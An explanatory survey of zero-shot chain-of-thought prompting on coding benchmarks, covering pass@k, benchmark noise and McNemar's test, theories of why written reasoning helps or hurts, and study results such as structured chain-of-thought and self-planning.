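# Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting on coding benchmarks: when it raises pass rates, why, and how the effect varies with model scale

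## What zero-shot chain-of-thought is and how coding benchmarks measure it

Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting is a way to get a language model to write out reasoning before answering. The user adds one general instruction to the question, typically "Let's think step by step", and supplies no worked examples. Researchers first used the technique on arithmetic word problems and logic puzzles. They later applied it to programming, where they can check its effect by running the model's code against tests.

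A language model is a neural network that continues a text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for each possible next token from all the text so far; the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The text that starts the process is the prompt. For code, the prompt typically holds a task description, a function signature and perhaps further instructions (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026, *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*). Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, including those the model produced. A model that has already written a paragraph of reasoning therefore draws its code from different probabilities than a model that starts on the code at once, and may be more or less likely to produce correct code.

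### The prompts

Direct prompting asks for the code or the answer with no instruction to reason first. Many papers call this "zero-shot" because the prompt contains no examples, but the label is easy to confuse with zero-shot chain-of-thought. A few-shot prompt puts several solved examples before the real task. If those solutions include reasoning, the method is few-shot chain-of-thought.

*Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses a direct prompt that consists of the question followed by "Answer:". The zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt both removes the "Answer:" cue and adds the instruction "Let's think step by step" after the question. The few-shot version puts solved examples before the question and keeps the same instruction at the end.

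Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) introduced zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. Their procedure calls the model twice. The first call sends the question with "Let's think step by step" at the start of the answer, and the model continues with its reasoning. The second call sends all of that back with a closing phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes the phrase, and a script takes the first number in the completion, so it records 375 from "probably 375 and 376".

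The arithmetic results made the technique famous. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of grade-school problems. Few-shot chain-of-thought with eight examples did better, at 93.0% and 48.7%. Accuracy depended a good deal on the prompt's wording. On MultiArith, "Let's think" alone reached 57.5%, and "Don't think. Just feel." reached 18.8%, about the same as no instruction. Smaller models benefited little.

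The gains were far from universal even then. Accuracy fell from 72.2% to 69.6% on AddSub, whose problems need no multi-step calculation, and from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the instruction appeared to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%, but that gain depended on the phrase used to elicit the final answer. When Kojima and colleagues used the plainer phrase "The answer is" in both conditions, direct prompting scored 54.3% and chain-of-thought 52.3%.

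None of the 12 datasets in the 2022 experiments involves writing code. The answers are numbers, multiple-choice letters, yes or no, and short strings. A few tasks, such as tracking objects through a series of swaps, are a little like following a program by hand. The results are a reason to try the instruction on code, but only weak evidence that it works there.

### One task under both prompts

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, carry the method over by appending "Let's think step by step" to the problem description, so that the model reasons first and then writes the program. Here is an invented task in the style of HumanEval, the best-known coding benchmark:

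```python
def longest_run(nums: list) -> int:
    """Return the length of the longest run of equal
    neighbouring numbers.
    >>> longest_run([4, 4, 7, 7, 7, 2])
    3
    """
```

Under direct prompting a model might respond with code alone:

```python
def longest_run(nums):
    best = run = 1
    for i in range(1, len(nums)):
        run = run + 1 if nums[i] == nums[i - 1] else 1
        best = max(best, run)
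    return best
```

This code works for the example in the description, but it returns 1 for an empty list, where the right value is 0. If a hidden test uses an empty list, the whole program fails.

With the instruction added, the model might first write: "An empty list has no runs, so the function should return 0 there. Otherwise, go through the list, extend the current run while neighbours match, and remember the longest." It then writes the same function with `if not nums: return 0` added as the first line, and the function passes.

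An example where reasoning hurts is just as easy to invent. A model could reason that a run needs at least two equal numbers, return 0 for `[4, 7]`, and fail a test that the direct answer passes.

Before any test can run, a script has to extract the program from the response. For free-form responses, Jadhav and colleagues use a script that looks first for the marks around a code block and then for function definitions. Reasoning text gives such a script more chances to extract the wrong text.

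### Pass@k

A program counts as correct only if it passes every test for its task. Researchers often generate several programs per task because a model can produce a different one each time. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k generated programs is correct.

The obvious way to estimate it is to generate k programs and see whether any of them passes, but that estimate is noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead generate a larger number n for each task, count the c correct ones, and compute

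$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

before averaging over tasks. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn at random from the n are all wrong. Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a task and 3 are correct. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, simply the share that are correct. For pass@5 there are 21 ways to choose five programs from the seven wrong ones and 252 ways to choose five from all ten, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.30)⁵ gives 0.83. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased, and on average it comes out too low.

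Many prompt comparisons generate only one program per task, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Pass@1 is then the share of tasks solved.

### The benchmarks

HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released with that formula, has 164 hand-written Python tasks. Each task gives a function signature and a description, and has 7.7 tests on average. HumanEval+ uses the same tasks with hundreds more tests for each.

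*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems). Crowdworkers wrote its 974 entry-level tasks, which usually have one-sentence descriptions and come with three tests each. The test set contains 500 of the tasks. The prompt shows the model the tests, whereas HumanEval keeps its tests hidden. Austin and colleagues checked and edited 426 of the tasks by hand because some descriptions were ambiguous or did not match their tests.

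Strong models now score so high on both sets that the scores barely separate them. Dai, Lu and colleagues (2024) therefore wrote *MHPP*, a set of 210 harder Python tasks with an average of 14 tests each. It has 30 tasks for each of seven kinds of difficulty, such as long distracting descriptions or neglected corner cases. GPT-4o solved 91.0% of HumanEval but had a pass@1 of 51.1% on MHPP. BigCodeBench is larger, with about 1,140 tasks, and Jin and colleagues describe it as emphasising complex instructions and calls to many different functions. Its programs average 33.5 lines.

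LiveCodeBench (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) is a growing collection of problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. It held 511 problems in May 2024. The benchmark records each problem's release date, so evaluators can test a model only on problems newer than its training data. This guards against contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or solutions in the training data.

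All of these benchmarks test code writing, in which the model produces a program from a description. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) tests execution prediction, using 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input and the output it produces. In output prediction, the model is given the function and the input and must state the output. In input prediction, it is given the function and the output and must find an input that produces that output. For `longest_run` from above, an output-prediction task would be to say what `longest_run([5, 5, 1])` returns, and an input-prediction task would be to find a list for which it returns 3. LiveCodeBench tests both code writing and output prediction.

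The distinction matters for chain-of-thought because executing a short program is already a sequence of steps that a model can write down, while writing code has no ready-made sequence. Skill at one also does not guarantee skill at the other. Further training turned Code Llama 34B into WizardCoder 34B and raised its HumanEval score from 53.7% to 73.2%, but Gu and colleagues found that WizardCoder did not significantly outperform the original on CRUXEval.

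Those two models are also the same scale, meaning they have the same number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Capability, or what a model can do, also depends on data and training. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters scored about the same on HumanEval as a Codex model with 85 million, which had trained far more heavily on code. Scale is less clear for newer models. Qwen3-Coder-480B, one of the models Jin and colleagues test, uses only 35 billion of its 480 billion parameters for any one token, and OpenAI does not publish the size of GPT-5.

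### The gain, and how much of it could be luck

The chain-of-thought gain is pass@1 with the reasoning instruction minus pass@1 with direct prompting, in percentage points. It can be negative. Rises from 50% to 55% and from 20% to 25% are both gains of 5 points, but the relative improvements are 10% and 25%, so relative figures make weak models' gains look larger. A model that already solves 96% of tasks can gain at most 4 points. Gains at pass@5 may differ from those at pass@1. On CRUXEval, chain-of-thought prompts made answers more varied and widened the gap between pass@5 and pass@1.

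A benchmark is a sample of the tasks that someone might have written, and a different sample would have given a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, the typical size of that accident, for a score p on n tasks:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model that solves 90% of HumanEval's 164 tasks, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 95%. The same formula gives the following for the other benchmarks.

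| Benchmark | Tasks | Standard error at 90% | Standard error at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 2.3 points | 3.9 points |
| MHPP | 210 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| MBPP (test set) | 500 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (May 2024) | 511 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| CRUXEval | 800 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| BigCodeBench | about 1,140 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

A gain is the difference between two scores, so it carries the sampling error of both. If the two scores were independent, a difference at 90% on HumanEval would have to reach about 6.5 points to be significant at the 5% level. Jin and colleagues report that GPT-5 solves 95.73% of HumanEval with direct prompting and 96.34% with zero-shot chain-of-thought, a difference of one task.

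The two scores are not independent, though, because both prompts face the same tasks, and a task that is hard under one is usually hard under the other. Comparing results task by task removes much of the noise the scores share. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates how much this helps on HumanEval for typical pairs of models scoring near 50%. A difference must reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison, but only 8 in a paired one. Pairing and averaging over many answers per task together lower the threshold to between 2 and 4 points. Averaging helps because part of the noise comes from the model, which may solve a task on one attempt and miss it on the next.

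When each task is run once under each prompt and either passes or fails, the standard paired method is McNemar's test. A task is a fix if it fails under direct prompting and passes with the instruction, and a break if the reverse happens. The gain is the number of fixes minus the number of breaks, divided by the total number of tasks. The test uses only the fixes and breaks. If the instruction made no difference, each of these tasks would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, so the p-value is the probability that tossing a fair coin once per task would give a split at least as lopsided. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) has a small worked example with 8 fixes and 1 break among 20 tasks, which gives a p-value of about 0.04.

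The test can distinguish between results that look identical in a table of scores. On HumanEval, 6 fixes and no breaks give a gain of 3.7 points with a p-value of 0.03, while 12 fixes and 6 breaks give the same gain with a p-value of 0.24. The second pattern is realistic. Gu and colleagues found many CRUXEval tasks that Code Llama and GPT-3.5 got right directly but wrong with a chain-of-thought prompt, though they found few such tasks for GPT-4.

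*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) applies McNemar's test to 10 repetitions of 154 tasks as if they were 1,540 separate pairs. Miller warns that several answers to one question are not independent draws, so pooling them this way will tend to make p-values too small for judging how the result would carry over to new tasks. The 2026 paper does correct for multiple comparisons, which matters just as much. Six models on six benchmarks make 36 comparisons, and about two would be expected to fall below the 5% threshold even if the instruction had no effect.

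## Theories of why writing out steps could help a model to code

The most developed explanation is that writing out steps lets a model do more calculations in sequence. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass every token of a text through the same fixed stack of layers. At each layer, the calculation for one token can use the previous layer's results for earlier tokens. A model with 40 layers can therefore carry out a chain of roughly 40 dependent operations before it has to produce the next token. A longer prompt adds calculations in parallel but doesn't lengthen this chain. The chain gets longer only when the model writes a token and takes it as input, because that token then goes through all 40 layers too.

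How much writing out steps could help depends on the task. Counting the positive numbers in a list takes many operations, but most of them can happen at the same time. When following five cups through a long series of swaps, each swap acts on the result of the one before, and nobody knows how to compress a long series into a fixed number of parallel rounds. A model that writes down the order of the cups after every swap only has to handle one swap at a time.

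### What the theorems prove

Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates. The depth of a circuit is the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth whose size grows at most polynomially with the input length, using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. A transformer that answers without writing out steps can solve only problems in TC⁰, if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.

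Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, apply this to arithmetic expressions evaluated modulo a prime. They show that if the number of layers is fixed and the width grows only polynomially with the length of the expression, then at some length no transformer can immediately give the right answer for every expression. If the model writes out the calculation one operation at a time, five layers of fixed width are enough for any length. The same holds for systems of linear equations, with four layers. In their experiments, small transformers that had to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while transformers trained on worked solutions learned the tasks and also handled longer inputs than they had trained on.

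How much the written steps add depends on how many there are. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work this out for an input of n tokens:

| Steps written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need logarithmic memory |
| About n | At least everything that a finite-state machine can decide |
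| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |

In the proof behind the lower rows, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, writing one token per machine step. The proof requires a slightly idealised attention mechanism and a modified form of normalisation between layers. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help, so a couple of sentences of reasoning on a long input may add very little.

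*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for transformers that use numbers of fixed precision, which is closer to real hardware. Without written steps, these models cannot even compute a majority for inputs of every length. With T steps, they can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks. The models needed no written steps for modular addition, which parallelises well, but they needed either written steps or many layers to compose permutations (the cups), square numbers repeatedly and evaluate circuits.

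Execution prediction closely resembles these tasks. A loop that updates a few variables moves from state to state, and a model that writes out the variables after each pass does what the proofs describe. The theorems give a reason to expect that writing out steps improves output prediction on long-running programs.

### What they leave open about trained models

The claim that models can solve some problems by writing out steps that they can't solve by answering at once rests on conjectures. Feng and colleagues assume that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, a class that contains it. Most theorists believe this, but *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out that no one has even proved that TC⁰ differs from P.

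A more practical limitation is that the theorems show only that direct answers fail once inputs grow to some length, which could be ten operations or ten thousand. CRUXEval's functions are short, and a model with dozens of layers may be able to run many of them in a single pass.

The positive results also show only what a model could do with some setting of its weights. They do not show that training finds those weights, or that "Let's think step by step" leads a model to write the right steps. Feng and colleagues set aside which prompt triggers the steps, and Kolaitis and Sengupta call it "a central challenge" to relate such results to trained models.

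There is stronger support for the claim that removing written reasoning limits a model. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit that holds for every transformer, however it was trained. The ceiling is the best accuracy that any circuit of a given fixed depth and polynomial size can reach on the task. A model's accuracy cannot exceed this ceiling if its reasoning text is deleted or replaced with something that does not depend on the original content. Small transformers trained on problems much like the cups behaved as the theorem predicts. A model that keeps its reasoning text can still reason badly, since the theorem only limits accuracy without it.

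A model that writes out steps can do much worse than one that answers at once. In the Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), Tong and Çakar compared the two kinds of model on a dataset of over 23 million logic statements. Reasoning helped when the problems were varied and each took only a few steps. When the problems had little variety and each needed a long chain of steps, models that answered directly did better by as much as 50 percentage points. A quick reading of the theorems would suggest nearly the opposite, because extra sequential computation should help most on long chains. Tong and Çakar attribute the result to long text diluting the information needed for the answer.

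### The information account

Jin and colleagues offer a different explanation, in terms of information. Let X be the task description, C the reasoning text and Y the correct code. They measure the value of the reasoning by the conditional mutual information

$$I(Y;C\mid X) = H(Y\mid X) - H(Y\mid X,C)$$

where H is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the code given only the description, and the second is what remains once the reasoning is known as well. Good reasoning makes the difference large. Poor reasoning, they write, may fail to reduce the second term or may even increase uncertainty, and they use this to explain why zero-shot chain-of-thought lowered average pass@1 in their tests.

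That last step does not work, because conditional mutual information cannot be negative. Suppose a task has two candidate algorithms, A and B, and from the description A is right with probability 0.9. The uncertainty is 0.47 bits. Now suppose the reasoning is muddled a fifth of the time, leaving A and B equally likely, and otherwise shows that A is right. The muddled text raises the uncertainty to 1 bit, but the average over all the texts falls to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 bits. The average can never rise, because someone who makes the best use of the evidence can ignore any that is useless. A drop in pass@1 must therefore have another cause.

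A second problem also affects the gains. In zero-shot chain-of-thought, the model produces C from X and some random choices of tokens, which together contain no information about the correct program beyond what is in X. So H(Y|X,C) equals H(Y|X), and the mutual information is exactly zero, however good or bad the reasoning is.

A model's reasoning text can bring out knowledge from its weights that the description lacks, such as how a library function treats an empty list. A different reader might learn something from that text, but the model generates the code from the same weights, so the text adds no information that the model doesn't already have. Reasoning from a stronger model can add information, because it can contain facts that the weaker model's weights do not. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5-Mini or DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning for all the more successful methods, and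 only the zero-shot version relied on each model's own.

The definition of Y also matters. If Y were the code the model goes on to write, the mutual information would usually be positive, because a plan helps to predict the code that follows it. But it would be just as positive for a wrong plan that the model follows faithfully.

Jin and colleagues use pass@1 and token counts as stand-ins for information, which they never measure directly, so their account is hard to refute. They attribute large gains on difficult benchmarks to high initial uncertainty, H(Y|X), which leaves more for reasoning to remove. But they attribute the larger gains from structured plans in statically typed languages such as Java and C# to low initial uncertainty, which the plans can exploit. Both explanations could be true, but if either high or low uncertainty can explain a gain, the theory predicts little. Their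 one numerical bound, that L tokens from a vocabulary of V can carry at most L log₂ V bits, applies equally to random text.

### Information that a limited reader can use

The idea can be made to work by measuring information as the amount that a reader with limited computing power can use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. For a reader with unlimited computing power, the message and its decryption contain the same information. For everyone else the decryption is far more useful, although decrypting only transforms the encrypted message.

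To measure this, they choose a family 𝒱 of predictors that the reader is able to use, and replace ordinary entropy with the lowest average error that any predictor f in the family achieves:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big]$$

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the conditional version, which measures what is usable in one variable beyond what another already provides. For reasoning text it would be

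$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(C\to Y\mid X) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X,C)$$

*REV* (2022) uses this quantity to score written explanations by how much they add to the input, so an explanation that only repeats the answer gets a low score.

This version can be positive even when a model writes C from X alone. A task description may determine that an empty list should return 0, but a model may not be able to work that out while it is also producing the first line of the function. Once the sentence "an empty list has no runs" is in the text, the model can read it. This also connects the two accounts, because the model does the computation by writing the steps and can then use the results when it writes the code.

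This still leaves open why writing out steps can do harm. Xu and colleagues require their family of predictors to include some that ignore the input, which again makes the measure non-negative on average, though it can be negative for a single case. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) interprets such a negative value as a case where the model would have done better to ignore the input.

A deployed language model, though, is one particular predictor with fixed weights. Nobody swaps in a better one when the reasoning turns out to be bad. For a fixed model f, the relevant quantity is the average change in the log-probability of correct code,

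$$\Delta_f = \mathbb{E}\big[\log f(Y\mid X,C) - \log f(Y\mid X)\big]$$

and this can have either sign. It is negative if the model trusts its own reasoning more than the reasoning deserves. That seems a better explanation of the losses than rising entropy. It is also less ambitious, since it gives no way to tell in advance which models will be too trusting.

### A program already contains intermediate steps

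All of this applies less clearly to writing code than to arithmetic, because writing a program directly already involves a good deal of sequential computation. When a model answers a word problem directly, it has only a token or two to get from the question to "375". When it writes a program directly, it may produce 200 tokens, and it runs all its layers for each one, with the earlier tokens as input. The line `best = run = 1` in `longest_run` already records a decision about which quantities to track, and the loop that follows can build on it.

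In their theorems, Li and colleagues define a problem as one whose answer is a single token, and He and colleagues prove a limit only for a constant number of passes through the model. Neither result shows that a model asked directly for a long program lacks sequential computation.

When a model writes a program, it also leaves much of the calculation to the computer that will run it. A model has to do the arithmetic itself to answer a word problem, but to write `sum(prices) * 1.2` it only has to know which calculation is needed. In execution prediction, the model has to work out the program's output itself, which is another reason to expect larger gains from writing out steps on that task.

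Reasoning before writing code could still help, because the first lines of a program often fix the algorithm. A model that has started on a greedy solution cannot go back and delete it if the problem turns out to need dynamic programming. Finished code also has no natural place for comparing two algorithms or working through the examples in the description. Any benefit is probably largest on tasks where an early choice is difficult and hard to undo.

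Comments offer a way to test some of this, since they let a model reason in words within the program. *Comments as Natural Logic Pivots* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured how hard commented programs were for WizardCoder models to predict, compared with versions that moved the comments into a list of steps before or after the code. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the average loss per token was 0.53 with the steps first, 0.56 with the steps last and 0.34 with the comments left in place. The order was the same for the larger model. The comparison favours comments somewhat, because the programs were originally written with them in place. Also, text that is easy to predict need not lead to correct code.

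They also compared prompts, after fine-tuning each model on 9,600 Python examples. These are the pass@1 scores in per cent:

| Model and benchmark | Direct | Zero-shot chain-of-thought | Asked for explanatory comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-7B, HumanEval | 35.93 | 22.40 | 39.17 |
| WizardCoder-3B, HumanEval | 33.37 | 17.28 | 34.17 |
| WizardCoder-7B, HumanEval | 52.80 | 42.50 | 52.95 |
| StarCoder-7B, MBPP | 42.79 | 26.45 | 41.11 |
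| WizardCoder-3B, MBPP | 35.98 | 21.38 | 34.79 |
| WizardCoder-7B, MBPP | 42.73 | 31.25 | 41.96 |

Reasoning before the code lowered these models' pass rates by 10 to 16 points. Asking for comments avoided nearly all of that loss, but it beat direct prompting only on HumanEval, and only StarCoder gained a useful amount there. Fine-tuning had taught the models to respond with a script straight away, so the chain-of-thought prompt may have lowered pass rates partly because it asked for an unfamiliar format. With ten attempts per task on HumanEval, WizardCoder-7B solved 75.20% of tasks with chain-of-thought and 74.59% without, so evidently it could still solve the problems but failed more often on any one attempt.

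Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Anywhere in Code Generation*, let a model stop to reason in the middle of a line. They argue that some difficulties only show up during implementation, when a plan made in advance is no longer much help. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, averaged 61.0% over four benchmarks. A chain-of-thought prompt raised the average to 62.3%, but while the score on MBPP rose 7 points, those on HumanEval and LiveCodeBench fell. Simply instructing the model to reason inside the code lowered the average to 56.9%.

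After reinforcement learning that rewarded passing tests, the model averaged 68.4% when it reasoned only before the code and 70.3% when it could also reason within it. Most of the improvement therefore came from training, and the position of the reasoning accounted for about 2 points. On LeetCode problems, a version with no reasoning before the code reached 66.6%, against 69.4% for the full method, so reasoning inside a program can replace much of the reasoning before it. The trained model paused to reason most often at assignments and return statements, and it tended to pause where its next tokens would otherwise have been especially uncertain. This fits the idea that some of the hard decisions arise while writing the code.

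The share of comments in a model's output is by itself a poor measure of how much the model reasoned. In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined 88 models on LiveCodeBench. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B solved 81.0% of the problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 81.5%, but comments made up 0.1% of the output of one and 71.4% of the other. Both are reasoning models that can work on a problem before they start the program, so their reasoning need not appear in comments.

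Their experiment with borrowed comments is more informative. Three strong models wrote solutions that began with a block of comments, and four weaker models received only the comments and had to write the code. Pass@1 rose for all 12 pairings, by 6.6 to 20.4 points. On problems the strong model had solved, the average gain was 17.2 points, while comments written for a different problem lowered pass@1 by 20.8 points. Pan and colleagues then tried ten prompts to get models to write equally useful comments for themselves. Most models showed no significant improvement, and the best case recovered about 24% of the gain from borrowed comments.

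This is roughly what we would expect from the argument about information. A weaker model can get new information from a stronger model's comments, while its own comments can only help it make better use of what it already has. The experiment also shows that code models use reasoning in words when it is correct. The weaker models' main limitation was that they couldn't produce such reasoning themselves.

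### A simple model of gains and losses

These ideas can be put together in a small formula. Suppose the model first writes a plan, which is either sound or unsound, and then writes code. Let q be the chance that the plan is sound, a the pass rate after a sound plan and b the pass rate after an unsound one. Let e be the chance that the scoring script extracts the code intact. Then

$$\text{pass rate} = e\,[\,qa + (1-q)b\,]$$

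and the chain-of-thought gain is this minus the pass rate under direct prompting.

Presumably *b* is low. *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) notes that written reasoning commits a model to one choice at each token, which can make it hard to recover from a wrong step. But *b* need not be zero, because a model can write good code in spite of a bad plan. A sound plan doesn't guarantee a pass either. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, weaker models that received Gemini's comments on problems Gemini had solved passed between 52% and 85% of the time, which is a rough estimate of *a* for those models.

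The three cases below are invented illustrations, each with e = 1.

| Illustration | Direct | q | a | b | With reasoning | Gain | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 18.5% | −1.5 points | 0.33 |
| Middling model | 45% | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 55.5% | +10.5 | 0.54 |
| Strong model | 93% | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 93.9% | +0.9 | 0.95 |

For the weak model, the calculation is 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.185. Its plans are usually wrong, and a wrong plan makes it fail tasks that it would sometimes have solved by coding directly. The middling model plans much better than it codes without a plan. The strong model plans best but has only 7 points left to gain.

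The last column gives the value of q at which reasoning makes no difference, (d − b)/(a − b), where d is the direct pass rate. A model that goes straight to the code still follows some approach, even if it never states it. If a and b are the same with and without a written plan, the break-even value is also how often that unstated approach is sound, and the gain is the improvement in q multiplied by (a − b). For the middling model, q rises from 0.54 to 0.70, and 0.16 × 0.65 gives the gain of about 10.5 points. If a program already serves as its own series of steps, writing a plan first may raise q only a little, in which case the gain will be small at any level of ability.

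In these examples the gain is largest in the middle only because of the numbers chosen. A weak model with q = 0.50 and everything else unchanged would gain 7.5 points. With three unknowns for every observed pass rate, the formula can fit any result, so it can't predict anything until q, a and b are measured separately. Real plans also come in more than two grades. The formula is mainly useful for identifying which quantities an experiment has to measure.

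It also shows how sensitive strong models' scores are to extraction. If the script recovers only 93% of the programs when reasoning text surrounds them (e = 0.93), the middling model still gains 6.6 points, but the strong model's gain of 0.9 becomes a loss of about 5.7, even though its code is just as good. The strong model's gain disappears once e falls below 0.99, which on HumanEval would take only two failed extractions in 164 tasks.

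## Prompt comparisons on a single model, and reviews that pool them

The most direct way to measure the chain-of-thought gain is to keep the model fixed and change only the prompt. Two studies from 2023 did this on coding benchmarks, but both were designed to show that a new kind of reasoning text beat the ordinary kind, and they mostly used few-shot prompts. Their results therefore provide less evidence about "Let's think step by step" than readers may expect from their titles.

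### Structured chain-of-thought

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation*, argue that reasoning about code should use the structures code is built from, namely sequences, branches and loops. They first prompt the model to state the program's inputs and outputs and then outline a solution using these structures. In a second call, they send the outline back and prompt the model to check it and write the program.

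They compared this method with three other prompts on Codex (code-davinci-002) and ChatGPT (the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5), generating 20 programs per task. Their "chain-of-thought" prompt contained three worked examples with reasoning, so it was few-shot chain-of-thought. None of the four prompts was the zero-shot instruction. The scores are in per cent:

| Model | Prompt | Examples | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@5 | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP pass@5 |
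|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Direct | 0 | 49.73 | 71.54 | 37.07 | 48.58 |
| ChatGPT | Few-shot | 3 | 52.47 | 74.10 | 40.00 | 53.13 |
| ChatGPT | Few-shot chain-of-thought | 3 | 53.29 | 75.52 | 41.83 | 54.57 |
| ChatGPT | Structured | 3 | 60.64 | 77.32 | 46.98 | 58.36 |
| Codex | Direct | 0 | 40.20 | 68.11 | 27.07 | 47.93 |
| Codex | Few-shot | 3 | 42.93 | 70.10 | 33.17 | 49.62 |
| Codex | Few-shot chain-of-thought | 3 | 43.79 | 71.56 | 35.66 | 50.11 |
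| Codex | Structured | 3 | 49.82 | 75.14 | 38.29 | 53.16 |

The main result is that structured prompting beats chain-of-thought prompting "by up to 13.79%". That is a relative gain. ChatGPT's HumanEval score was 53.29% with chain-of-thought prompting and 60.64% with structured prompting, a difference of 7.35 percentage points.

Adding ordinary reasoning text to the examples in the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 to 2.5 points across both models and both benchmarks. On HumanEval, ChatGPT scored 3.56 points higher with the chain-of-thought prompt than with the direct prompt, but 2.74 of those points came from examples that contained no reasoning. The gain also depends on which examples the prompt contains. When Li and colleagues tried two other sets with ChatGPT, the chain-of-thought score on HumanEval fell to 52.81% and 51.36%. The second score is below the 52.47% that few-shot prompting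 without reasoning had reached with the first set.

The advantage of structured prompting is larger, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one. The three baseline prompts generated code at temperature 0.8, while the structured method generated outlines at 0.8 and code at 0, so its programs were less likely to fail because of an unlucky token. The structured method also used a second call, which instructed the model to look for errors.

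A further experiment helps separate these influences. Replacing the branches and loops with plain steps, while keeping the statement of inputs and outputs, lowered ChatGPT's score from 60.64% to 55.67%. If nothing else about the procedure changed, the structure added about 5 points, and the method's other differences from ordinary chain-of-thought added about 2.4. But outlines written as pseudocode, which has just as much structure, reached only 55.23%. Li and colleagues think pseudocode forces the model into implementation details too early. That may be right, but then the benefit depends on a particular level of detail as much as on structure.

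### Self-planning

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Self-planning Code Generation with Large Language Models*, similarly argue that a chain of thought describing a program line by line is about as hard to get right as the program. They instead ask the model for a short plan of subtasks. In the first call, they show it eight tasks with hand-written plans and ask for a plan for the new task. In the second, they add that plan to the task description and ask for the code.

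They tested Codex with greedy decoding, one program per task. Their eight examples came from HumanEval itself, which left 156 tasks for the test.

| Prompt | HumanEval | HumanEval with extra tests | MBPP (checked subset) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 48.1% | 37.2% | 49.8% |
| Few-shot, no reasoning | 52.6% | 44.2% | 53.5% |
| Few-shot chain-of-thought | 53.9% | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| Self-planning | 60.3% | 46.2% | 55.7% |

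On HumanEval, self-planning gains 12.2 points over direct prompting, or 19 tasks, which the paper reports as a relative improvement of 25.4%. The result is much weaker with the extra tests, where self-planning leads few-shot chain-of-thought by one task and few-shot prompting without reasoning by three. A three-task lead cannot give a p-value below 0.25 on McNemar's test, regardless of how many tasks were fixed and broken. Self-planning still leads direct prompting by 14 tasks, but examples alone provide most of that gain.

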